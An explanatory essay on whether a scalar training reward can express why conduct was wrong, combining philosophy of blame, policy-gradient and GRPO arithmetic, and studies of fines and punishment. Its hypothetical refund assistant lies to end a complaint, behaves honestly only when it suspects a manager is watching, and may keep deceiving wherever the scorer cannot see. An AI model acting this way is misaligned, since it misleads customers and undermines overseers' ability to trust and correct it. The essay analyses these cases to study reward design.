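# Whether a scalar reward signal can express why conduct was wrong

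## What blame says and what a reward signal is

Blame is a response to someone whose conduct, attitude or character the blamer takes to be wrong. It may be a belief, a feeling, a rebuke or a change in how the blamer deals with the person, and philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making that way of acting more or less likely. The score, called the reward, is a scalar, meaning a single number with a size and a sign. Developers use this method to make language models, the systems behind chat assistants, more honest and less harmful, so numbers now serve some of the purposes that moral criticism serves among people. Whether a number can express why conduct was wrong, or only that it was, depends on what criticism expresses and on where a number could hold that content.

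A customer writes to a shop to ask about a refund, and the assistant, which could be a person or a program, wrongly answers that the shop has issued it. The assistant may have misread the record, taking a refund on another order for this one. It may never have opened the record, since refunds have usually gone out by the time customers ask. Or it may have read the record correctly and given the false answer to end the complaint. In all three cases, the customer reads the same sentence and waits for money that nobody has sent. A manager who learned the facts would still criticize the assistant differently in each case.

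The assistant that answered without checking the record could have been at fault in either of two ways. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart describes a man who runs through a crowded street to catch a friend for a beer and badly injures a child. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* (1984), Smart calls the man reckless if he knew that he would probably hurt someone, and negligent if he did not think of it but should have. Likewise, the assistant was reckless if it knew it was guessing, and negligent if it never thought to check.

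### Grading and blaming

Smart asked in 1961 what blame adds to a low grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), he held that to dispraise someone is only to grade them as a member of a kind, much as a shopper judges one apple better than the rest. A referee who writes that a young philosopher's prose is poor dispraises her without blaming her. Blame also implies that the person is responsible for the conduct or trait.

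Smart distrusted the part of blame that goes beyond influencing behaviour. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), he compared ordinary talk of wickedness to belief in a yellow stain on the soul, and proposed replacing the question of who was responsible with "Whom would it be useful to blame?" In the nursery rhyme where a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, Smart saw no use in blaming the blacksmith more than for any other small lapse, because he had no reason to expect the result and blame might make him so nervous that he shod more horses badly. Similarly, a sailor does well to praise a captured enemy submarine commander, all of whose skill did harm, because the praise will make the sailor's own crew braver. Someone who sets the size of a training penalty by its effect on later behaviour is following Smart's advice, and if he was right about blame, a number that corrects behaviour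 well leaves out very little.

In *Blame*, the philosopher Michelle Mason (2011) sides with P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" started much of the modern debate. Strawson complained that accounts treating blame as a useful kind of grading miss something vital. Mason also reports a logical difficulty with these accounts. Even if blaming a man would reform him, that does not show he is blameworthy, just as the benefits of believing a falsehood do not make it credible.

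Hieronymi (2004) explains this difference between a judgement and a tool in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*. She argues that blame centres on a judgement that someone showed ill will towards others, or disregard for them. People reach a judgement by asking whether it is true, and its good or bad effects have no bearing on that. Hieronymi imagines an evil demon who will make somebody suffer if you reach a certain true conclusion in mathematics. You may then have a duty not to do the calculation, but if you do it anyway and do it soundly, there is nothing wrong with the conclusion itself. A penalty, however, is an act, and its effects are among the proper reasons for imposing it, so a trainer can have good reasons for a large penalty that have nothing to do with how bad the conduct was.

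Hieronymi argues that a judgement can sting by itself, whereas many philosophers assumed that an emotion or a sanction had to be added to explain the force of blame. Plain descriptions often matter to people, who mind whether their conversation is dull and mind others thinking so. Resentment concerns the regard that one person showed another. It matters to people to stand in relations of mutual regard, and a true judgement of ill will means that such a relation no longer holds. Hieronymi rejects the view that blame stings because it gives a low grade to something deep in a person. A chess player's reasoning and choices are on display in a game, but nobody blames him morally for a blunder.

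The chess player can answer his critics by playing better next time. Hieronymi argues that someone who has wronged another person cannot answer simply by not doing it again, because the wrong has changed the relation between them, and that calls for an apology or some gesture of repair. A training penalty aims only at better conduct next time. If the assistant misread the record, reading more carefully and sending the customer the right information would settle most of the matter. But if it lied, it would still owe this customer an apology or some repair, even if it told the truth to every later one.

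A person can judge that someone showed ill will without blaming him. Tognazzini, in *Blame as a Volitional Activity*, imagines two people who commit an armed robbery together, one of whom truly believes that the other showed ill will but does not hold it against him. People can also blame without making the judgement, as when someone says "I know it's not his fault, but I blame him anyway". Tognazzini finds it unclear whether Hieronymi identifies blame with the judgement or only says that the judgement can carry the force of blame. These cases count against identifying the two, but much less against the weaker claim that a central part of blame, whatever else it involves, is a statement about how the agent regarded other people. The weaker claim is the one that bears on reward signals.

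### Permissible conduct with a bad meaning

T. M. Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions* separates whether conduct was permissible from what it meant, two questions that people often confuse. For Scanlon, an action's meaning for a person is the significance that person has reason to give it, in view of the agent's reasons and the relationship between the two people. Allan Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. Sparing the man is permissible, and indeed morally required, but not because of the publicity. Gibbard recalls a distinction that W. D. Ross drew in 1930 between an "act" and an "action". The act here is sparing the man, which is right whatever the tyrant's motive. The action is sparing him for the sake of publicity, and Ross applies moral goodness and badness to actions.

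Followers of the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed from Aquinas, think motives can affect whether an act is permissible. They hold that bombing in order to kill civilians is forbidden, even where bombing a factory and foreseeing as many civilian deaths is not. Scanlon argues against them. But the tyrant's case doesn't depend on who is right about bombing, and a similar case can arise in customer service. An assistant might truthfully tell a customer that no refund has gone out, but only because it suspects that a manager is reading the exchange. Anyone scoring accuracy would give the reply full marks. By contrast, an honest misreading gets a bad mark even though the assistant had no bad motive.

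Scanlon bases his account of blame on what actions mean. To call someone blameworthy is to claim that his action shows something about his attitudes that impairs the relations others can have with him. To blame him is to make that judgement and to take one's own relationship with him as changed in the way the judgement makes appropriate. In Scanlon's example, his friend Joe makes cruel jokes about him at a party, and blaming Joe could involve no longer confiding in him or ending the friendship. Similarly, the refund customer has reason to ask for a reference number next time after a misreading, but after a lie she has reason to doubt that the assistant's answers are meant to inform her at all.

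An obvious objection is that people also blame strangers. George Sher points out that most victims of car theft do not know the thief. Scanlon replies that all rational agents stand in a "moral relationship," which rules out harming or lying to one another, requires helping when it is easy, and includes a disposition to be pleased when things go well for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether such a general relationship explains why people blame strangers. That doubt is reasonable, because it is hard to see what the relationship adds to the thought that the thief did wrong.

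R. Jay Wallace makes a different objection in *Dispassionate opprobrium* (2011), that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame". For Wallace, to blame someone is to feel one of the reactive attitudes because of what the person did, whether resentment at a wrong done to oneself, indignation at a wrong done to others or guilt at one's own wrong. He argues that a revised friendship has none of the opprobrium that makes blame what it is. Mason makes the same objection using Scanlon's concession that someone who blames Joe might just feel sad. She imagines that Joe's indulgent mother is also at the party and tells him to stop because his jokes make Scanlon sad. The mother sees that Joe is doing wrong, but she gives him only an unhappy outcome to avoid, and Mason thinks this shields him from blame. A training rule that deducts points whenever a customer goes away unhappy is open to the same criticism,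 since it leaves out any claim the customer had to the truth.

Scanlon replies that taking Joe's conduct seriously involves more than a judgement with a feeling attached. It means seeing one's reasons for dealing with Joe differently and intending to act on them. Sher adds that people blame Nero for burning Rome without feeling much. Scanlon's main argument concerns luck. Two men drive with equal recklessness, and one of them kills a child who runs into the road. If blame were only a reaction to the attitudes that conduct displays, both drivers should receive equal blame, yet people blame the one who killed the child far more. Scanlon's explanation is that this driver's fault, though the same as the other's, has had a much larger effect on other people's lives.

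*Salience, Imagination, and Moral Luck* (2017) uses moral luck to challenge Scanlon's own view. Two men each believe they fathered a woman's child, and both abandon her. The child seems entitled to blame them equally, but only one of them was ever his parent, and which one is a matter of luck. The example suggests that relationships alone do not settle how much blame is due, though the reactive view still lacks an explanation of why people blame the two drivers differently.

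Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, takes a more accommodating position. He says that blame takes many forms and claims only to describe one of them, reactive blame. He still prefers it to Scanlon's "withdrawal", because anger reflects a continuing investment in the relationship. He also considers the worry that angry disapproval, being aversive, works as an incentive and so might seem to give people the wrong kind of reason to behave. This worry applies with more force to training penalties. Wallace answers that the pressure belongs to a process of acknowledgement, apology and amends, which turns the offender back towards the moral reasons that he disregarded. So even Wallace, who puts the most weight on the sting of blame, does not think that the sting is enough. He and Scanlon agree that blame responds to the agent's attitudes, but they differ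 over what has to accompany a judgement about those attitudes.

### What a criticism can convey

Criticism of the refund answer can convey up to four things. The first is direction, that the answer was bad and the assistant should not give it again. The second is degree, or how bad it was. The third is the standard the answer broke, for instance that a shop must not tell people false things about their money. The fourth is the fault in the assistant's reasons, that it gave the answer to get rid of her. These vary separately. The misreading and the lie break the same standard of accuracy for different reasons, and a rude reply and a false one might be equally bad but break different standards. Degree is also ambiguous, as the two drivers show, because it may measure how bad the agent's attitude was or how much harm resulted. A critic who gives only a total does not show how much each contributed.

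Philosophers draw a related distinction between thin and thick evaluation, which Bernard Williams brought into wide use in the 1980s. Thin terms such as good, bad, better and wrong evaluate without describing much. Thick terms such as callous, generous or dishonest also indicate how something is good or bad. Direction and degree are thin evaluations. "Inaccurate" is a little thicker and fits all three refund answers. "Careless" fits the assistant that did not check, and "dishonest" fits only the one that lied, because dishonesty depends partly on what the speaker knew and intended.

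Philosophers have long disputed whether a thick term can be separated into a description and a thin verdict. R. M. Hare thought it can, so that "dishonest" would combine a certain describable pattern of conduct with disapproval of it. John McDowell doubted that anyone could pick out the pattern without sharing, or at least understanding, the evaluative outlook that gives the word its point. On Hare's view, the designer of a scoring system who could specify the pattern would only need to give it a negative score. If McDowell is right, any specification will misclassify some cases that a competent speaker would classify easily.

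### Policy, reward signal and reward function

A policy is the set of probabilities that a learning system assigns to each possible action in each situation. Suppose a customer asks about a refund that the record doesn't show. The assistant's policy might give a 70 per cent chance to saying that no refund has gone out yet, 10 per cent to offering to check, and 20 per cent to the false reply. A real language model assigns probabilities to successive fragments of text, and far more replies are possible, but the idea is the same.

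The reward signal is the single number given for an act or for a whole attempt, say −1 for the false reply. The number does not normally appear in the text that a language model reads. A training program multiplies it by a direction of change and uses the result to adjust the model's internal settings so that the 20 per cent goes down.

A reward function assigns a number to every situation and act, and each reward signal is one of its outputs. Much of the field works on the assumption, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the total of these numbers. The function is written r(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the act, and it always gives the same output for the same inputs. If s contains only the customer's question and the record, and a contains only the words of the reply, then the misreading, the unchecked answer and the lie are the same input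 and must receive the same reward.

Designers can give the reward function more inputs. A log of which records the assistant opened would distinguish the unchecked answer from the misreading and the lie. To distinguish the misreading from the lie, the function would also need evidence of what the assistant took the record to show. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before it replies, that text may supply some, though such evidence can mislead, as it can with people. A reward function can still give different numbers to different reasons, as long as the reasons leave some trace in its inputs.

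### Where the content could lie

Suppose a designer does all this and settles on −1 for a misreading, −3 for an answer without a check and −10 for a lie. The designer means that the first is a slip, the second negligence and the third a betrayal of trust. A reward's content might be located in what its designer meant, and people who discuss what a reward "says" are often discussing that.

If a designer's rule gives −10 for a lie and −3 for an unchecked answer, the signal distinguishes the two, but only by size. If the same rule gives −10 for disclosing a customer's password, the number alone cannot distinguish that disclosure from a lie. Someone with the designer's table of penalties could sometimes work out the fault from the number. A learning system in ordinary training has no such table, only the adjustments that follow from the numbers.

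A signal's content might also lie in how it changes the learner's conduct, and in which situations. After a −10 for the lie, the assistant might become less likely to deceive customers about anything. It might stop mentioning refunds. It might start opening the record first, which would not help, because the assistant had already read the record when it lied. Or it might keep deceiving people where the evidence does not reach the scoring rule. One penalty is compatible with all of these outcomes, and a long series of penalties narrows them down only to the extent that the scored cases differ. An employee whose manager says "you lied to her" may also misunderstand, but the words rule out most of the misunderstandings. The learner can also pick up something the designer did not intend. A designer who gives bonuses for short replies, only to save customers time, may produce an assistant that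 has stopped admitting when it is unsure.

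## One false answer, penalised by a number

Suppose that, when the customer asks about her refund, the assistant's policy gives a probability of 0.5 to the honest reply that no refund has gone out, 0.4 to the false reply that it has, and 0.1 to refusing to discuss refunds. The assistant gives the false reply, and a trainer scores it −1. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule that turns such a score into a change in the learner, and the methods that developers now use on language models are close relatives of it. In modern notation the rule, called a policy-gradient update, is:

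Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the settings that determine the policy (in a language model, its billions of weights), and Δθ is the change to them. The step size α is a positive number that the trainer picks in advance, and R is the reward. The last part is the gradient of the log-probability of taking act a in situation s. It has one entry for each setting, which measures how fast that log-probability would rise if the setting went up slightly. Moving the settings along the gradient makes the act more likely. The reward enters the formula once, as a multiplier, so a negative reward reverses the movement.

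With only three possible replies, each can have a setting of its own, called a logit. The policy raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The gradient then takes a simple form, which a University of Edinburgh lecture writes out. The entry for the reply taken is one minus its probability, and the entry for every other reply is minus its probability. With a step size of 1, the whole update looks like this:

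| Reply | Probability before | Gradient for the false reply | Change in logit after a reward of −1 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.71 |
| False | 0.40 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.10 |

The false reply loses more than half of its probability, and the honest reply gains all of it, although the trainer scored only the false reply. The honest reply's logit rose by 0.5 because its probability was already 0.5, and the refusal's rose by 0.1 because its probability was 0.1. Had refusal started at 0.5 and honesty at 0.1, the same −1 would have left refusal at 0.71 and honesty at 0.10. The penalty moves the assistant away from one reply and towards whatever it was already inclined to do instead.

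According to notes titled *Multi-armed Bandits*, reinforcement learning differs from other kinds of learning because its training signal evaluates the action taken instead of giving the correct one. *bits per sample*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The sky is". Ordinary training on text supplies the next word, "blue", and strengthens whatever in the model would have produced it. If a model trained by reward guesses "halcyon", it learns only that the guess was wrong, and it may have to try something like 100,000 other words to find the right one.

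A language model writes a reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so it doesn't have one logit per reply. The log-probability of the reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the reward multiplies the whole sum. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes how the training program gives every token in the reply the same value. If the false reply opened by thanking the customer for her patience, the update makes both the thanks and the lie less likely. Some trainers score single steps of an attempt, which narrows the problem, but each score still acts on its step in the same way.

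### What a bigger penalty does

In this bare version of the rule, a bigger penalty has a bigger effect. A reward of −3 on the same false reply gives probabilities of 0.92 for the honest reply, 0.03 for the false one and 0.06 for refusal. A reward of −10 leaves the false reply with a chance of about 1 in 75,000. But the three logits always move in the same proportions, with the honest reply up five, the false one down six and refusal up one. A penalty of −3 with a step size of 1 produces the same change as a penalty of −1 with a step size of 3. The designer may have set −10 for betrayal and −1 for a slip, but the two penalties move the assistant's logits in the same direction and differ only in how far. A person who knows about a fine can treat it as a price and weigh it before acting, whereas the −10 enters the assistant's training only after the reply, when it sets the size of the update.

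Developers seldom put the raw reward into the learning formula. To reduce noise, they first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, and call the difference the advantage. Williams proved that a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged as long as it does not depend on the act taken. One common baseline is the average of past rewards. McGill University course material explains that, with this baseline, adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on learning once the average has adapted.

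A baseline can cause an update to reinforce a penalised reply. If rewards for the assistant's replies to questions like this one have averaged −2, a reward of −1 for the false reply becomes an advantage of +1, and the update raises that reply's probability from 0.40 to 0.65. An honest reply would have earned a higher reward and a larger increase in probability, so over many attempts honest replies still come to dominate. But the sign of the advantage shows only whether a reply did better or worse than usual. Someone who lies to a customer has wronged her even if his earlier conduct was worse, and a comparison with his average leaves that out.

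Reward clipping is cruder because it replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to +1, rewards of −1, −3 and −10 all become −1. If the designer chose those values to distinguish a slip, negligence and betrayal, the distinction is lost before the update begins. Many current methods also clip the update itself. *SVoT* (2026), a method for training models in spatial reasoning, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Once a penalised token has become less likely by a set fraction, further passes over the same attempt stop pushing it down, however large the penalty was.

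### Eight attempts at the same question

The most widely used of these methods for reasoning tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits it with the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse of the field. The model answers the same question several times, often eight or sixteen, and a checker scores each answer. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average:

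advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the assistant answers the refund question eight times, and a checker gives 1 to an honest reply and 0 to a false one. Bay and Yearick derive what each false reply receives, which for two-valued rewards simplifies to −√(successes/failures). If only one reply is false, it gets −√7, or about −2.65. If four are false, each gets −1.00, and if seven are false, each gets about −0.38. The sentence, the customer and the checker's verdict are the same in all three cases, and only the results of the other attempts differ. An assistant that almost always lies is therefore penalised about a seventh as much per lie as one that lies once.

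Suppose the trainer decides that honesty matters more and replaces 0 and 1 with −10 and +10. With seven honest replies the mean is 7.5, so the false reply falls 17.5 below it. The standard deviation also grows twentyfold, from 0.33 to 6.61, so the false reply is still 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. Any two numbers would give this result as long as honesty gets the higher one. If one reply in the group is faulty and the other seven are honest, the faulty reply gets the same normalised score whether the designer's table assigns the fault −1, −3 or −10.

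The sizes of the penalties in the table matter somewhat again when a group contains several kinds of fault. With six honest replies at 0, one unchecked answer at −3 and one lie at −10, the unchecked answer gets an advantage of about −0.41 and the lie about −2.53. But if the other seven replies are lies, the unchecked answer's −3 becomes an advantage of +2.65, and the update strongly encourages answering without checking. If all eight replies are lies, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the assistant does not change.

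| Honest replies | False replies | GRPO advantage of each false reply | Advantage with only the mean subtracted | Size of GRPO's whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −2.65 | −0.88 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 | −0.38 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from Bay and Yearick's main theorem. When rewards are 0 or 1, the group's update equals the average gradient of the correct replies minus the average gradient of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The size of the update therefore depends on how much the rewards within the group differ. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight whose replies are all correct or all incorrect at 44 per cent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that its hardest questions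 produced a usable update on about two steps in a training run, compared with about five for easy ones.

Developers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that it biases training by weighting questions according to their difficulty, and proposed Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the same complaint, because a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation and division inflates its advantages. By Bay and Yearick's theorem, however, the update as a whole is still largest for an even split. Without the division it would be 0.11 for a seven-to-one split and 0.25 for an even one, so dividing raises the lopsided group's relative weight, but its update is still smaller. Dr. GRPO also corrects for original GRPO's averaging over reply length, which penalises a long false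 answer less per token than a short one.

Work published in 2025 and 2026 uses both conventions. *SVoT* divides by the standard deviation, as does *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a method for locating findings in medical images. DAPO, another popular variant, also divides but discards unanimous groups. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing generally worsened final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle. The AI company Thinking Machines subtracted only the mean in its experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*.

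Subtracting only the mean restores the effect of scale, since rewards of −10 and +10 then give advantages twenty times as large as rewards of 0 and 1. But this multiplies every update in the run by the same factor, as changing the step size would. Many developers also use the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by its recent typical size and so cancels most of that factor. The ratio between penalties can survive when a designer gives −3 for one fault and −10 for another in the same run, and it expresses how much worse one fault is than the other.

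### A sentence written in digits

A number can encode far more than how bad an answer was. A computer stores every text file as what amounts to one long number, so a trainer could in principle write the whole criticism into the reward. If A is 01, B is 02 and so on, a reward of −0.12090504 spells "lied". With enough digits, the reward could encode what the assistant did to the customer and why that was wrong.

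The update rule has no step that decodes the digits. Under the same code "rude" is −0.18210405, so a rude reply would get a penalty about one and a half times as large as a lie would, only because R comes later in the alphabet than L. Both words lower the probability of the false refund reply from 40 per cent, "lied" to 37.0 and "rude" to 35.6. If the program normalises rewards within a group where only one reply has a fault, both penalties become −2.65 and the difference disappears.

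The objection does show that the limit isn't a lack of room in the number. A developer could build a system that has learned the code and takes the number as an input, as it takes the customer's question. The system could then read the reason from the digits, but the number would be a message, and the developer could just as well have sent the words.

Some researchers give the model criticism in words. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model written feedback on its first answer during training and let it answer again. They then trained it either to produce the improved answer at the first attempt or to predict the feedback. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses critiques and the model's own failed attempts to write better answers, and reports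 that its method learns 2.2 times as efficiently as training on scalar rewards alone. In both cases the model processes the criticism as language, which it can't do through the multiplier in the policy-gradient formula.

### The weights behind the reply

A better objection is that the update multiplies the reward by a gradient, a list of billions of numbers that depend on how the learner came to give its reply. Williams called each number an "eligibility". If a small change in a weight would have made the reply much more or less likely, the weight has a large eligibility and the update changes it a lot. Suppose two assistants with different weights give the same false reply, one because it misreads refund records and the other because it has learned that such replies end complaints. The same reward of −1 produces a different update in each, concentrated on the weights that mattered for its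 answer. If a wish to end complaints produced the second assistant's reply, the penalty may weaken that wish.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the training program usually counts that text as part of the attempt. If the assistant wrote that telling the customer her refund was done would make her go away, a penalty makes that reasoning less likely as well as the reply.

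In defence of rewards, a penalty can change a motive that nobody has identified, and two penalties of equal size can correct different faults in different learners. Someone who judged training only by the size of the penalty would miss both effects.

However, the two updates differ because the assistants differ. The penalty is the same number for both, and Williams describes it as broadcast to all units of the network. A drug that happened to weaken a man's wish to be rid of people would also change his motives, but we would not call the drug a criticism. The gradient also follows the steepest route to making the false answer less likely, which may not involve changing the motive.

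Repetition helps to some extent. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that over many attempts the features that go with reward add up while the others cancel out. If so, the thanks to the customer will recover, because honest replies contain thanks too. But the features that add up are the ones that go with the checker's verdict. If the checker fails every false reply, it fails misreadings and lies alike, and the feature that adds up is the falsehood they share. To fail only the lies, it would need inputs that already distinguish them from misreadings.

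Rewards for good conduct raise the same difficulty. When the assistant tells the truth only because it suspects a manager is reading, the update strengthens whatever produced the answer, including the suspicion. *bits per sample* suggests that rewards for correct answers may likewise not separate a model that thought a problem through from one that matched it to a familiar pattern. Researchers have also changed what a language model learns from the same rewarded conduct by changing only its instructions during training.

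### How much one verdict teaches

Information theory puts a ceiling on a pass/fail verdict. If the assistant passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict, measured in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half, as with a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When the assistant gives the false reply 40 per cent of the time and the checker fails only that reply, each verdict carries about 0.97 bits on average. The average falls to about 0.70 after the first update, when the false reply is at 19 per cent, and to 0.08 once the assistant lies in only one reply in a hundred. Verdicts therefore provide the least information about the rare lapses of a mostly honest system.

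A normalised reward can carry slightly more information than the verdict, since the same failure can receive −2.65 or −0.38. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* reports an argument by the researcher Yingru Li that a scalar advantage carries at most log₂ of the batch size in bits, which is three bits for a batch of eight. In the refund case, the extra information is about how the other seven replies did.

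*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one verdict, and that an agent on a long task may write a million. By contrast, ordinary training on text provides about three bits per token, even late in the process. Thinking Machines calculated that a training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provided at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes). For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, the same calculation gives 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

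A finer scale lets a reward carry more information but doesn't ensure that the learner benefits. Oxford AIGI notes that a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones, even where partial success has a sensible score. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a trainer who scored every token could supply information in proportion to the length of the attempt, so the one-bit limit is a design choice.

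Such small amounts of information can have large effects. Morris and colleagues took a model that solved 76 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and trained it with GRPO, allowing only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, to change. Its score rose to 91 per cent, compared with 83 per cent after training on worked solutions under the same restriction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that a reward supplies few bits but that all of them concern the result the trainer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from text is irrelevant to any one task. On this account, the method works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, because the reward selects among abilities that the model gained in earlier training.

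This explanation gives the defender of rewards some support. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about honesty, and a few well-placed verdicts might bring out a general disposition to be honest that no single verdict describes. But the essay explicitly assumes that the reward measures exactly what the trainer wants, and whether a reward can do that is the point in dispute when the criticism is of someone's reasons. Suppose that misreading the record, not checking it and lying are equally likely causes of the false refund reply. Naming the actual cause would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A checker that sees only the reply and the record gives the same verdict in all three cases, so its verdict supplies none of those bits, however often the trainer repeats the test. A trainer who knew the cause could use the verdict to mark it, failing lies and passing misreadings,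 but then a false answer that left a customer waiting for money would pass if it was an honest mistake.

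## Fines for late parents and punishments for forbidden toys

People who pay a fine know about it and draw conclusions from it, unlike a language model in training. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment that the two economists ran in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract mentioned no consequence for the parents.

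For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child whenever a parent was ten or more minutes late. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels per child, and the teacher who had waited got none of the money. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

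| Average number of late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the six centres that fined late parents rose for several weeks, settled at about twice its old level, and did not fall when the fine ended. Each of the six had more late arrivals during the fine than before it, while lateness at the other four centres changed little.

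The fine of 10 shekels was small but not trivial. Babysitters in Israel charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came after half past four, so the fine was about what a babysitter would have charged for the wait. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and mention that many American centres charge high fees and seem to have few late parents.

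### What the parents concluded

One explanation is that the fine showed parents how lenient the manager was. Before it, they did not know what would happen if they came late too often, and the manager might have excluded the child, so they were late only in moderation. Once she announced a fine of 10 shekels, they had reason to believe that this was the worst she would do. Gneezy and Rustichini modeled this as a game in which some owners can expel a child and others can only charge a fine, and parents can't tell which kind they are dealing with. An owner who could expel a child would do so once lateness became excessive, so an owner who charges a fine reveals that she can't. Parents value a delay at more than the fine, so they choose to be as late as they like. Cancelling the fine does not make the owner look any stricter, which would explain why lateness stayed high afterwards.

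"A Fine Is a Price" offers an explanation based on social norms. Parents may at first have seen the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. The fine turned her waiting into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they find convenient. These two norms don't explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, so the paper adds a third, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concedes that needing three norms for three facts is not ideal. It also considers a simpler explanation. One more late parent adds little to a teacher's burden if she is already waiting for others, so the fine may have tipped the centres into a state where many parents came late because many others did.

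The data were not enough to tell which of these explanations was right. In the first two, parents inferred something beyond the amount of the fine, either that the manager was lenient or that they could pay to be late. A fine added to a monthly bill also conveys little of the opprobrium that Wallace thinks is essential to blame.

In 2005 the economics site Econlib quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who doubted that anyone had enforced the experiment's procedure as described. He found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he complained that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a follow-up at ten centres over 18 weeks, with records for each family and managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it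 was significantly higher after the fine ended than while it was in force. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. The result held up, but the same researchers obtained it with almost the same design.

Other evidence is mixed. In online surveys about the day-care situation and about paying income tax, respondents said that a fine would make them comply more, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Survey answers about hypothetical situations are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, but they are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

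Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tested the price explanation more directly. Subjects accepted payment for a task, and anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. When the fine went to the partner, average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work, but fines made selfish subjects more reliable and subjects who cared about others less reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the subjects who cared about others complied more, because they could no longer see it as compensation for the breach, only as a penalty.

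Wording and timing can matter as well. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let people take money from another person and attached a penalty of the same value in two forms. A fee paid before taking the money significantly reduced the total they took, while a fine paid afterwards had no significant overall effect. This fits poorly with the view that a price always licenses conduct and a fine always condemns it. In these experiments, the amount alone did not determine a penalty's effect, because people also responded to who received the money and when they had to pay.

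### Punishment with and without a reason

Psychologists in the 1960s studied penalty size more directly. Most of their evidence came from animals, and Solomon (1964) concluded from it that the effect of punishing an established habit depends strongly on the intensity of the punishment. Experiments with children usually put a child in a room with attractive toys and punished the child for choosing certain ones, often with a sharp "No" and a loud noise. The adult then left, and a hidden observer recorded whether the child touched the forbidden toys. In an experiment of this kind, *Some factors influencing the efficacy of punishment training for inducing response inhibition*, Parke and Walters (1967) varied the intensity of the noise and whether it came as the child reached for the toy or after the child had picked it up.

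In a later experiment, published in 1969, Ross Parke also varied whether the adult gave a reason, for example that the toy might break. According to the usual textbook summary, when children got little or no explanation, a loud noise worked better than a soft one and an early noise better than a late one. When they were given a reason, they resisted the toys better overall, and the intensity and timing of the noise mattered much less.

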